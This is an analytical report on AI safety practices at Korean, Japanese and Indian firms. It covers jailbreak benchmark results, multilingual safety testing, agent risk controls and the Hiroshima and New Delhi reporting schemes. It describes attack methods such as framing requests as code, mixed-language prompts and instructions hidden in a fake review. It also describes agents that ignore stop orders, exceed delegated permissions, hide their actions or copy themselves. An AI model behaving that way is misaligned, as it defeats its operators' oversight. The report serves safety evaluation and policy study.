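| LG's EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 81.5% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 100% | 41.8% |

Mi:dm was the safest of the four models, though this made it somewhat less useful, and more than a third of the hostile prompts still succeeded against it. In the group of categories that includes weapons, privacy, copyright and illegal behaviour, 40.8 per cent succeeded. KT counts even implicitly harmful answers as successes, so many of the harmful answers may have been mild. KT does not report a separate figure for weapons.

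KT presents the overall result as the best among the Korean models, which is true of the three it tested. If KT had set a threshold, it would also have had to say how many successful attacks are too many. A 40 per cent attack success rate might be tolerable for requests to copy a film but not for requests to make a pathogen, even if every rival model did worse.

KT's main remedy is SafetyGuard, a set of filters for what users ask and what a model answers. One filter checks an answer every 100 characters as the model writes it, so the operator can cut off a harmful reply partway through. KT has released this filter for others to use. It is a practical safeguard for services KT runs itself.

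### Dangers that a translated test misses

KT has also worked with Korea University on a test for models that read images as well as text. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests translated from English miss harms that depend on local history and politics. In one example, a model falsely links North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a South Korean pro-democracy movement of 1980.

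KSAFE-MM has 14,135 samples in the same eleven categories as KT's report. Of these, 1,650 adapt general dangers to a Korean setting. The other 12,485 start from Korean subjects, which Asia Today says include rental-deposit fraud and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands. Language and setting affect the results even for general dangers. When Kim and colleagues adapted an existing English test to Korean culture, the share of successful attacks rose from 29.4 to 38.2 per cent.

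The twelve models tested included one from SK Telecom and one from Naver. On the Korean subjects, Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK gave harmful answers to 10.4 per cent of prompts, the lowest rate of the twelve, but it refused 51 per cent. SK Telecom's A.X-4.0-VL-Light refused 2 per cent and gave harmful answers to 43 per cent. On the general dangers, it gave harmful answers to 61.6 per cent, the highest rate of any model.

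Disguising a request often drew a harmful answer. Google's Gemma 27B gave harmful answers to 13.4 per cent of plain questions, but to 74.2 per cent when the researchers presented the request as a program to execute. In all three model families that Kim and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model gave more harmful answers than the smaller one, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

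Two AI judges marked the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge thought so. In a check of 300 answers, the automated verdict matched human annotators 81.3 per cent of the time. That much error is unlikely to explain the wide gap between Naver's and SK Telecom's models, but it may explain small differences between models ranked next to each other.

The weapons category has 1,162 samples, about 8 per cent of the total. The judges decide whether an answer is harmful, not whether its instructions would work, and a general-purpose AI model is bad at assessing whether a synthesis route would succeed. Kim and colleagues regard weapons as a general danger that existing tests already cover, and they concentrate on what those tests miss.

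There is a good case for this division of labour, because chemistry does not vary by country, whereas few foreign laboratories would think to ask about Korean rental deposits. However, when an American company tests whether its own model will help with weapons, the results do not apply to SK Telecom's model, so someone still has to run those tests on the Korean models.

### Safety training at SK Telecom and "future risk" at LG

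SK Telecom has a stronger reason to run them than Kakao does for Kanana-2, because its A.X K2, from August 2026, has 688 billion parameters and its weights are public. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how developers taught the model to handle dangerous requests. They assigned each safety prompt to one of 50 combinations of subject area and task, each with its own written safety rules. They then generated example answers that followed the rules and removed any that were unsafe or refused too readily.

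About 0.9 per cent of the roughly 9 million examples SK Telecom used in this stage of training (82,860) were safety examples. A model may need far fewer examples to learn when to refuse than to learn mathematics, so the low share does not show neglect. Safety was also one of the goals of a later stage of training. Safety training is a way to mitigate risk, but it does not set a risk threshold.

LG AI Research reviews risks project by project. In *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*, an article on its 2025 ethics report, the laboratory says it evaluated about 60 projects and identified 219 potential risks. It has developed its own classification of AI risks, the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, to deal with threats in advance.

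LG's safety benchmark, KGC-Safety, includes a category for "future risk". LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) uses the benchmark to cover safety, one of its eight areas of evaluation. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, a table on a website that collects benchmark results, divides the benchmark into universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivity and future risk. LG's K-EXAONE model scored 95 on future risk, ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 90.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 62.5. An earlier LG model, EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 46.7.

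"Future risk" could cover anything from job losses to systems that resist being switched off, and which of these LG tested is unclear from the score. The rise from 46.7 to 95 suggests that LG trained K-EXAONE to respond more safely to questions about these risks, since a stronger model would probably look more dangerous on a test of dangerous abilities. That training is worth doing, but LG could not use the score to decide when a model has become too capable to release.

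LG AI Research has since announced K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters. It averaged 94.6 across KGC-Safety and ROK-Fortress, a test of safety on geopolitically sensitive subjects. LG again compares the result with rival models, but this comparison does not establish what score would be too low for release.

### Kakao's emergency controls and loss of control

Kakao's rules for agents come closest to a safeguard against loss of control, although Kakao presents them as ethics. At its October conference, the company introduced six principles called SPIRIT: safety, privacy, inclusivity, responsibility, individual autonomy, and transparency and trustworthiness. A second document, NORMA, sets out how to apply them. Both draw on South Korea's national AI ethics principles, and seven outside advisers helped prepare them.

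According to Shim, Kakao divides the risks of autonomous agents into five areas and links them to measures such as human oversight, emergency control, limits on permissions and data protection. The failures below are invented examples involving an agent that organises a dinner in a KakaoTalk group chat.

| Area | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Who holds control | The agent keeps contacting restaurants after the user tells it to stop |
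| Goals | It looks for the cheapest table, although the group asked for a quiet one |
| Permissions | It pays a deposit when the user only let it check prices |
| Sources | It follows instructions hidden in a fake review |
| Interactions | It gives a guest's phone number to a restaurant's booking agent |

Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager in Kakao's AI safety team, said an agent's chain of actions can go wrong as a whole even when every answer it gives looks normal. Park Seo-rin reports that Ha wants users to be able to intervene and developers to decide at the design stage which data and permissions each action needs and where a person should supervise it. Developers would then build and test the service against those limits. Kakao plans to turn this into a three-step checklist and start using it in services by the end of 2026.

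The first three rows of the table are small cases of loss of control, in which an agent ignores an order to stop, pursues the wrong goal or takes powers nobody gave it. Safety researchers worry about the same faults in far more capable systems. Kakao also wants a tool that detects, at each step, whether an agent has exceeded what the user delegated. Evaluators could then count such failures.

Even so, Kakao's measures seem designed for an agent that makes mistakes, not one that works against its operators. An emergency stop is of little use if the agent hides what it is doing or has copied itself elsewhere. To test whether a model would do either, Kakao would have to give it a reason and an opportunity to evade its controls, then see what it does. Neither Shim nor Park Seo-rin describes such a test.

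One of AssurAI's 35 risk factors is "loss of human agency and autonomy", by which Lim and colleagues mean that people who rely on AI may stop thinking for themselves. SPIRIT's principle of individual autonomy likewise concerns the user of a service. The human disempowerment in Naver's 2024 framework is a different risk, despite the similar wording.

Kakao has therefore adopted some of the tools for preventing loss of control, but it applies them to agents in its services and sets no limit on how capable a model may become. Like Naver and Samsung, it has not published a rule for withdrawing an agent that repeatedly exceeds its instructions, though the planned detector could provide the figures needed to set one.

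## Japanese firms: reporting under the Hiroshima Process

On 7 February 2025, the day the last four companies joined the Seoul commitments, seven Japanese firms said they would take part in the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, which is also voluntary. Participants answer a public questionnaire on how they manage the risks of AI. *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the seven as the telecoms companies NTT, KDDI and SoftBank Corp.; Fujitsu and NEC, which build IT systems for other organisations; the online retailer Rakuten; and the AI developer Preferred Networks.

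The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in May 2023 while chairing the G7. The G7 leaders' first list of topics included governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, according to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), a government body. The voluntary code of conduct that followed has 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, which goes beyond the leaders' list, developers should pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves.

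### A questionnaire without a threshold

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the questionnaire at the G7's request. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, begins with a question about how a firm defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Later questions cover how the firm tests whether a model is fit to leave development, how it protects model weights and how it handles incidents. Others cover privacy, copyright, watermarks and the United Nations' development goals. A firm could answer every question in full without naming a level of risk at which it would hold a model back, whereas setting such thresholds is the central commitment in the Seoul text.

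The OECD publishes the answers as it receives them, without verifying them, and warns that taking part does not certify that a firm follows the code. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) count 12 pages in the report from NTT, 18 in the one from the Japanese industrial group Hitachi and 23 in the one from Amazon. The reports also vary widely in content, and *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes this partly to the form's loose structure.

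Japanese firms joined the scheme more readily than firms from any other country. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists 25 reports in the first round, of which nine were Japanese and seven American. The Japanese total rose from seven to nine when Hitachi and the AI company ABEJA joined in November 2025. Neither Naver nor Samsung had reported by the end of November 2026, when the only Korean entries came from a preparatory school and the firm By My Side Labs. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI answered the questionnaire and also signed the Seoul commitments, so firms could take part in both schemes.

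Six of the Japanese firms (NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI, Rakuten and Hitachi) have since reported again, and the OECD published the new reports on 2 October 2026. Their 2025 answers are no longer their latest, but they show what the firms chose to say about severe risks without being asked for a threshold.

### What six firms said in 2025

The comparison below draws on NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and the reports that NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI, Rakuten and Preferred Networks published under the same title in April 2025. The third column gives the firms' answers to a question about "systemic risks", the question on the form that most clearly called for discussion of large-scale harm.

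| Firm | How it classifies risks | How it addresses systemic risks | Nearest thing to a condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | By use: prohibited, high or limited | Brings in risk and legal specialists | Rules out prohibited uses |
| NEC | By data flows and business processes | Applies internal guidelines for each line of business | Scores security flaws before shipment |
| Fujitsu | By European ethics guidelines, with a focus on bias and vulnerabilities | Includes AI in its quality assurance | Checks whether a project is ethically acceptable |
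| KDDI | By use | Consults outside advisers and an industry association | Reviews a checklist at the planning stage |
| Rakuten | By Japanese and international standards | Exchanges views in the same association | Reviews security, privacy and intellectual property |
| Preferred Networks | By Japanese guidelines on AI in business and AI quality | Has an AI governance team within company-wide risk management | Requires security tests |

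None of the six firms names a systemic risk in reply to that question. They also do not mention weapons or loss of control in their answers on identifying and managing risk, although the code they were reporting against covers both.

NTT's prohibited level is the firmest limit in the table. NTT bases its definitions of risk partly on the EU's AI Act, and slides by its subsidiary NTT Docomo Business list social scoring and subliminal manipulation as examples of what that law bans. If NTT follows the same list, it would refuse to build a system that scores citizens, even if the underlying model were weak. But the level applies to uses, so a test showing that one of NTT's language models could help someone carry out a poisoning would not make the model prohibited, and NTT could still sell it for another use, such as mortgage advice.

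In their reports, the firms treat cyberattacks mainly as a threat to their own systems. NTT is researching a defence that "automatically tracks and adapts to the evolution of cybersecurity attack techniques". Fujitsu has a scanner that checks language models for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities, and a guardrail that blocks attacks on them. These tools could stop an attacker from tricking a customer's chatbot into revealing its data, but they would not show whether the chatbot could help the attacker break into a hospital's network.

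NEC could most easily set a numerical threshold, because it already uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) before shipping a product. CVSS rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, but NEC gives no cutoff, such as never shipping a product with a known flaw rated 7 or higher. Customers could check whether NEC had kept to such a limit. Even so, the limit would cover only flaws in NEC's own software, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding flaws in other people's software.

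Of the Japanese firms' reports, KDDI's comes closest to addressing weapons, though only indirectly. Its subsidiary ELYZA, which develops language models, removes harmful material from training data by hand, using a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. That list includes indiscriminate weapons, so ELYZA may be removing text that would help someone make them. However, the only examples KDDI gives of filtered material are offensive, discriminatory and sexual content.

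The remark closest to addressing loss of control comes from a stakeholder dialogue that KDDI held separately. Participants said that different AI systems could interact across networks and produce "unpredictable outcomes", and recommended that KDDI share information about incidents and countermeasures with its business partners. The concern is sensible for a telecoms company whose customers may connect their AI agents through its services, but the recommendation is much weaker than a rule for shutting the agents down.

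The main safeguard in KDDI's 2025 report is a planning-stage checklist, which internal auditors follow up with interviews. Early review saves work, because a team can drop a bad idea before writing any code. But at that stage nobody can know everything a trained model will be able to do, which is why the Seoul text also includes later assessments. KDDI also runs tests in an isolated environment before launch, but it does not state any result that would prevent the launch.

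Fujitsu's ethics check and Rakuten's reviews could stop a release, but neither firm says what would lead it to stop one. Fujitsu reviews all its AI deals and uses its check to decide whether a piece of business is ethically feasible. Rakuten assessed 48 uses of AI in the first three months of 2025 and says its test results help it find ways to reduce a risk "to an acceptable level", but its report does not define that level. Rakuten is stricter with other developers' models, which it adopts only if they meet its security requirements.

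Some of the firms instead define risk in terms of harm to the company. Rakuten defines it as "uncertainty that may affect the achievement of management objectives". On its website, NTT says its organisations need to manage AI risks such as fines, breaches of contract, and social and ethical criticism. These risks overlap with risks to the public when a faulty service leads to a lawsuit, but a company could easily underestimate a danger that it would never have to pay for.

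### Developers with models of their own

Several of the Japanese firms train their own models and so, like Samsung, cannot rely on another developer to address the most serious risks. NTT has sold its tsuzumi language model since March 2024, yet it answered the OECD form's question about protecting model weights by saying that its systems use existing foundation models, which it does not currently train further. That answer fits a firm that integrates other companies' models better than it fits the developer of tsuzumi, although NTT adds that it restricts access to trained models and datasets.

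NTT later published safety results for tsuzumi 2 in *プロンプトインジェクションに対する取組* (NTT, 2025), a slide presentation on prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in a model's input). The company compared the model with six others, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored them from 0 to 5 on misuse, bias, leaks of information, misinformation and dialogue with AI, using benchmarks such as the Japanese dataset AnswerCarefully. Like Kakao's score for Kanana-2, these results measure a model's answers rather than its capabilities.

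Preferred Networks, which develops the language model PLaMo, is inconsistent in its report about red-teaming. In one answer it says it is "considering" red-teaming its language model products, while in others it says it already carries out such tests "as necessary". Both could be true if it had red-teamed only other products. The company planned to evaluate its systems with AnswerCarefully and with BBQ, a test of bias in question answering. It does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it, so outsiders may never learn whether it ran these evaluations. The OECD's list showed no second report from Preferred Networks or SoftBank by the end of November 2026.

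Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup that works on automating scientific research, does not appear on the list in either round. KDDI mentions an investment in the startup, but only as an example of its support for new AI companies. A threshold would be useful in Sakana's field because a system that designs and runs its own experiments could speed up dangerous research as well as useful research. Reporting is voluntary, and a firm may have internal rules that it has not submitted to the OECD. Still, the public cannot learn from the Hiroshima Process how Sakana would decide that a research system was too capable to run or release.

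### The case for describing practice

The Japanese firms already have systems for keeping faulty products from customers, and they have extended these systems to AI. Fujitsu treats AI risks as "quality issues" and manages them under the same company-wide guideline as its other software and services. Its engineers know the procedure, and a chief quality officer oversees it. A separate framework for catastrophic risks would need its own staff and tests, and Fujitsu might never use it if its models stay far from being that dangerous.

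Fujitsu and NEC also sell mainly to businesses and public bodies, so they know who their customers are and can agree with them on what a system is for and who may use it. As part of the contract process, Fujitsu gives customers as much detail as they require on a model's performance, biases and vulnerabilities. An anonymous user seeking help with a weapon would have trouble getting access to a system that a bank uses internally for paperwork. This protection does not cover Rakuten's openly released models or language models that NTT offers to the general public.

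Japanese policy encourages this approach. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of human-centred AI, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic risks. The definition could cover catastrophic risks but does not mention them. In its AI Guidelines for Business, which NTT, KDDI, Rakuten and Preferred Networks all cite, the government asks firms to recognise risks and take the necessary measures voluntarily. It revised the guidelines in April 2025 and March 2026. The institute argues for such flexibility on the grounds that AI products now change every month or quarter.

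Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 did not change that approach. NTT Docomo Business says that Japan relies on guidelines instead of regulation and that the act is meant to promote innovation, whereas the EU imposes strict rules and penalties. A University of Tokyo flyer (2025) presents the Hiroshima Process as aligned with the act. The university's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2026), a guide for firms that want to take part, says society needs "not to halt technological progress, but to continue using it responsibly". Japanese firms that describe their practices without setting limits are doing what their government has asked.

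This explains why the firms are free to omit thresholds, but not why they chose to, since the Seoul commitments are also voluntary and open to revision, and Japan's government accepted the ministers' account of severe risks. A more likely reason is that Japan had launched the Hiroshima Process a year before the Seoul summit, and its firms joined the scheme their own government was promoting.

The firms also expect a commercial benefit. At a University of Tokyo event (2026), one speaker described the aim as a virtuous cycle in which "trust leads to business value". In the university's flyer, NTT calls AI risk management a matter for collaboration between companies, not competition. Competitors may well share more about their methods if they know nobody will later hold them to a fixed limit.

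### What a description cannot do

A company cannot breach a description of its practices as it can breach a promise, though the description can be false. Suppose Rakuten tested a new model, found that it wrote very convincing fraudulent emails and decided that the risk was acceptable. Releasing the model would be consistent with its 2025 report. If Rakuten released the model without testing it, the report would be inaccurate and critics could fairly complain, but they would first need to find out, and the OECD does not check whether the reports are accurate.

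The reports are still useful. A bank choosing between NEC and Fujitsu can ask each to write the tests it describes into the contract, with a binding pass mark. The OECD (2026) invites organisations to update their reports every year, so readers can also check whether a firm has stopped mentioning a safeguard. Both methods work best for harms to customers. The victims of a chemical attack would have no contract with the company whose model helped the attacker, and the next annual report would come too late to protect them.

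The OECD has since moved its form closer to the Seoul text. In version 2.0, launched on 2 June 2026, it asks how an organisation defines thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless reduced. A note to that question in the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* cites the Seoul commitments as one model. The note also allows thresholds based on the scale, impact and reversibility of a harm, which may suit firms that sell services better than a list of dangerous capabilities would. The OECD also asks who decides whether to deploy a model, on what evidence and with whose approval.

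A Japanese firm can now publish a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks without signing the Seoul commitments, but the reporting form doesn't require one. An organisation without formal thresholds can instead describe its policies, decision criteria or governance processes, much as the Japanese firms did in 2025. A firm can also tick a box saying it has defined extra safety measures for dangerous capabilities, and the OECD will publish that answer without checking it.

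## Indian firms: responsible AI for clients and for many languages

Infosys, an Indian company that builds and runs software for other businesses, published its answers to the same OECD questionnaire as the Japanese firms in January 2026. It used the first version, which had no question about thresholds. Infosys and its larger rival Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) deploy AI for corporate clients, often using models trained by other companies, and their policies mainly cover how clients use it. Other Indian developers, such as the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, train their own models for Indian languages. Four of these developers made voluntary promises at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, in a text with "frontier AI" in its title.

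### Infosys and the client's use of AI

Infosys's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2026) sorts uses of AI into four risk levels: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. The levels resemble those in the EU's AI Act, which Infosys lists among its guides. The company prohibits systems that pose an "unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and safety" and places strict obligations on high-risk ones.

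Suppose an insurer asks Infosys for an agent that reads medical claims and recommends which to pay. Infosys would have to assess the risks of this use, and would probably call it high-risk because a wrong refusal could leave a patient without treatment. Staff would check the project for privacy and copyright problems. Testers would then attack the agent, both by hand and automatically. The team would log each weakness in a risk register and deal with it before launch. Afterwards, Infosys would keep testing for bias and drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's behaviour.

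Infosys also has an advantage over a single insurer because it works on AI systems for many clients. Its Responsible AI Office looks for new weaknesses in these systems, works out which projects have them and sends the fix to every affected team. If fraudsters found a way to make one insurer's AI claims agent approve false invoices, Infosys could fix similar agents at other clients before anyone attacked them.

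The process is much weaker on severe risks. Infosys mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. Asked about systemic risks, it says its assessments help to find "the specific systemic risk for a Use case implementation". But a review of one use at a time could easily miss a systemic risk, which by definition reaches beyond a single use, as when a hundred banks depend on the same faulty model.

Infosys has a stopping rule. Like NTT, it prohibits any use at the top risk level, "unacceptable". But it gives no test for that level and no example of a prohibited use, so two assessors could disagree about how to classify the insurer's agent. It also doesn't specify who can reject a project. Outside auditors periodically check the company against ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard for which Samsung's appliance division also holds a certificate.

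The public sees little of this work. Infosys shares its evaluation results as its client contracts allow, and reports incidents publicly only when a contract or compliance rule requires it. This is understandable, since a contractor can hardly publish a bank's weaknesses. But it means that if the claims agent wrongly refused thousands of patients, only the insurer and perhaps its regulator might find out.

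### TCS and the configurable policy

Both companies sell responsible AI as a service. Infosys calls its suite Scan, Shield and Steer, and uses the first part to track a client's legal obligations, vulnerabilities and compliance. TCS offers a "5A framework" whose phases are assess, analyse, align, act and audit. Clients get policy templates for their industry, tools that enforce the policies and dashboards that show the results. A bank could set its dashboard to raise an alarm if approval rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points.

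TCS promises to automate compliance "without the need for manual intervention". Software can reliably check some rules, such as whether a chatbot has told customers that it is a machine. It is much less suited to deciding whether a model has become too dangerous to use, and TCS describes no threshold for that decision. A client could write a threshold into the policy it configures, but that policy cannot limit TCS itself.

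TCS's *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report* (2026), a filing to India's stock exchanges, lists the company's own policies, which cover whistleblowing, procurement, health and safety, employment, social programmes and the environment. None is specifically about AI, although the Tata Code of Conduct, which TCS applies across the whole list, may address some of what an AI policy would.

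The filing also covers dated targets under nine principles of responsible business. For the environment, TCS has promised to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys by 90 per cent between the financial years 2016 and 2030, and it reports a cut of 84 per cent so far. This shows that TCS can make a commitment outsiders can check, but it says it has no such target under the principle on safe and sustainable goods and services.

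### Leaving the model to its developer

Infosys and TCS can reasonably reply that whoever trains a model should test it for dangerous abilities. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the New Delhi summit, describes a partnership in which Infosys builds Anthropic's Claude models into its Topaz platform for regulated industries, starting with telecoms. TCS announced a partnership with Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and has published a framework. Repeating Anthropic's weapons tests for every insurer Infosys serves would be expensive and would probably reveal very little.

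How well this works depends on the supplier. Two weeks before the Anthropic deal, TCS announced a partnership with Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no safety framework listed in METR's index in December 2025. TCS could require every supplier to have such a framework, much as Rakuten requires other developers' models to meet its security standards. Neither TCS's account of its 5A framework nor Infosys's report includes this requirement.

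Contractors also alter the models they use. Fine-tuning on a client's data can weaken a model's safeguards, and the original developer may never see the altered version. If a contractor retrains an open-weight chemistry model for a pharmaceutical client, the contractor and the client may be the only ones able to test the result.

TCS will earn money from frontier AI without training a frontier model, as Samsung does with its memory chips. According to The Asia Group, OpenAI will be the first customer of TCS's HyperVault data centre business, with 100 megawatts of capacity that could grow to a gigawatt.

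### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. Some accounts, including Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, omit the word "Impact", which makes the text sound more like the Seoul commitments than it is.

The Asia Group names eleven signatories of the New Delhi promises. Four are Indian: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The other seven are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all already promised to set risk thresholds when they signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. None of the four Indian developers has signed the Seoul commitments, so they are in much the same position as Kakao, which signed only the softer pledge. Infosys and TCS are not among the eleven.

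The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports that the companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data. They also promised to evaluate their systems in a selection of languages and cultural contexts, and to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages. These promises are quite different from those in paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments.

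| | Seoul, paragraphs II and IV | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| What companies measure | How close a model is to a threshold for severe risk | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages |
| Who chooses the measure | The company, which must explain its thresholds | The company, which keeps "flexibility" over tools, benchmarks and systems |
| What a bad result requires | Mitigation or, if that fails, no development or deployment | Nothing specified |
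| First deadline | The Paris summit, for a framework with thresholds | The next summit, in Switzerland, for usage statistics |

Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) describes the New Delhi text as an attempt to move companies from broad pledges towards measurable outcomes. The text calls for measurement but sets no level that companies must reach, so a developer could find that its model gets half of all questions in Tamil wrong and still keep its promise.

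The usage statistics should help governments plan training and see which jobs are changing. They are unlikely to reveal dangerous misuse, because aggregation hides rare events. If one conversation in a million concerned producing a toxin, a company with 100 million conversations would have 100 of them, but a table of uses rounded to a tenth of a per cent would show them as zero.

Reactions to the text differed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors, but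 that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The Carnegie Endowment describes the summits' focus as shifting gradually from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the effects of AI in daily life in New Delhi. By this account, the summits had been moving away from Brakel's concerns well before India hosted.

### Languages and safeguards

The promise to test in many languages could still help against severe risks if the companies applied it to them. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for cyberattacks. It cites emerging evidence that a model's safety training can be less effective in languages other than English, especially those with little training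 data. Attackers can also mix two languages in one request or write one language in another's script. Many Indians do both every day when they type Hindi in Latin letters and mix in English words.

A test of usefulness and a test of safeguards need different arithmetic. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in 21 Indian languages and 60 per cent in one other. Its average refusal rate is

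(21 × 99 + 60) / 22 ≈ 97 per cent,

which looks respectable. But an attacker can choose the language, and in the weakest one 40 per cent of the requests get past the safeguards. A developer that wants to serve everyone should publish the average and the spread. A developer worried about weapons should set its limit on the worst result.

Sarvam and the other Indian signatories are well placed to find such gaps, because they work in these languages every day. Kim and colleagues found something similar in Korea, where attacks adapted to local culture succeeded more often than the English originals. But the New Delhi promises as reported do not mention weapons or cyberattacks, so a company can fulfil them by testing only questions about subjects such as farming and school fees.

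### Inclusion first, and Sarvam's larger model

Vaishnaw argued publicly for these priorities. In Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, he says that AI should be "not only powerful but also inclusive, development-oriented and globally relevant". Inclusion matters even for routine uses of AI. If a benefits service answers 2 per cent of questions wrongly in English and 10 per cent in Santali, then among 100,000 Santali speakers who ask one question each, 8,000 more get a wrong answer than if the service worked as well in Santali as in English. They may lose money they are entitled to.

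India also has binding rules against deception, as its partly voluntary approach is strictest about harms that people already suffer. Mint reports that under amendments the government notified in February 2026, platforms must label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material, including deepfakes, within three hours of an order from a court or the government.

The heads of the large service companies talk about AI mainly as a business matter. TCS chairman N. Chandrasekaran told shareholders that enterprises are rapidly adopting generative AI and AI agents, according to IANS's *TCS scales up 'Human+AI' strategy amid enterprise AI push*. At the New Delhi summit, the chief executives of Infosys and TCS, Salil Parekh and K. Krithivasan, joined a panel on whether agents are disrupting the sale of software by subscription, according to Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* (2026). Infosys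 praises the Hiroshima Process as "a practical and balanced approach to global AI governance" that fosters innovation while ensuring responsibility.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 have little visible influence on these companies' policies. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said in IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) that the guidelines stand for inclusive growth without stifling innovation. In its Hiroshima report, Infosys cites ISO standards, the American NIST risk framework, the EU's AI Act and UNESCO's ethical principles, but not the Indian guidelines. The market probably explains much of this. TCS, for example, earns 94.1 per cent of its turnover from exports, so it has good reason to study foreign rules first.

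Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urges the Indian government to go beyond voluntary measures and shape AI safety through legislation, again with the aim of inclusive governance.

Sarvam now trains its own models, so the argument that Indian firms adapt models trained elsewhere no longer applies to it. At the summit it launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger of which supports 22 Indian languages. *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that the company now plans a model with more than a trillion parameters, built from scratch in India and priced at a fraction of what global rivals charge. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, and the new model may still trail the leading ones. But no foreign developer will have already tested whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

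Sarvam may soon be able to explain how it would handle the results in the Hiroshima Process form. The Asia Group expects the New Delhi signatories to report their progress through channels such as this form, which since June 2026 has included a question about how an organisation sets thresholds for severe risks. Sarvam could answer by stating a threshold or, as the form allows, by describing its policies instead.

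## SoftBank's case for building superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of SoftBank Group, wants his company to lead the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI). SoftBank Group is the parent holding company of SoftBank Corp., the mobile carrier that took part in the Hiroshima Process. In letters to shareholders, conference speeches and a meeting with South Korea's president, Son has argued for developing ASI quickly. He bases his argument on a forecast that he has revised several times.

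### A forecast that keeps moving

Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, reported Son's 2023 speech at SoftBank World, the group's corporate conference. AI News (2024) and Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, covered the 2024 shareholder meeting. The table below takes later statements from Son's letters, RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, a CNBC interview covered in Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*, and wallstreetONLINE's *SoftBank-Chef Son* (2026). Son expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people across a broad range of tasks, to arrive before ASI.

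| Occasion | What Son expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank World, October 2023 | AGI | Within ten years |
| | AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity | By 2030 |
| Shareholder meeting, June 2024 | AGI, up to ten times as capable as an average person | In three to five years |
| | ASI, 10,000 times as intelligent as people | By 2035 |
| Letter to shareholders, June 2025 | ASI, which surpasses the human brain (no multiple) | "On the verge" |
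| Meeting with President Lee Jae Myung, December 2025 | ASI, 10,000 times smarter than people | No date |
| CNBC interview, June 2026 | AI that designs its successors and becomes smarter than everyone | Within two years |
| Letter to shareholders, June 2026 | ASI "guided by wisdom" | In Son's seventies (he was 68) |
| SoftBank World 2026 | A world of 100 trillion AI agents in which humans are no longer the highest form of life | By 2040 |

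Between 2023 and 2024, Son greatly lowered his forecast of AI's intelligence in 2030, but the change is easy to miss because both forecasts used the number ten. In 2023 he expected AI to have ten times the intelligence of all humanity. Eight months later he expected it to be one to ten times smarter than humans, apparently meaning individual people.

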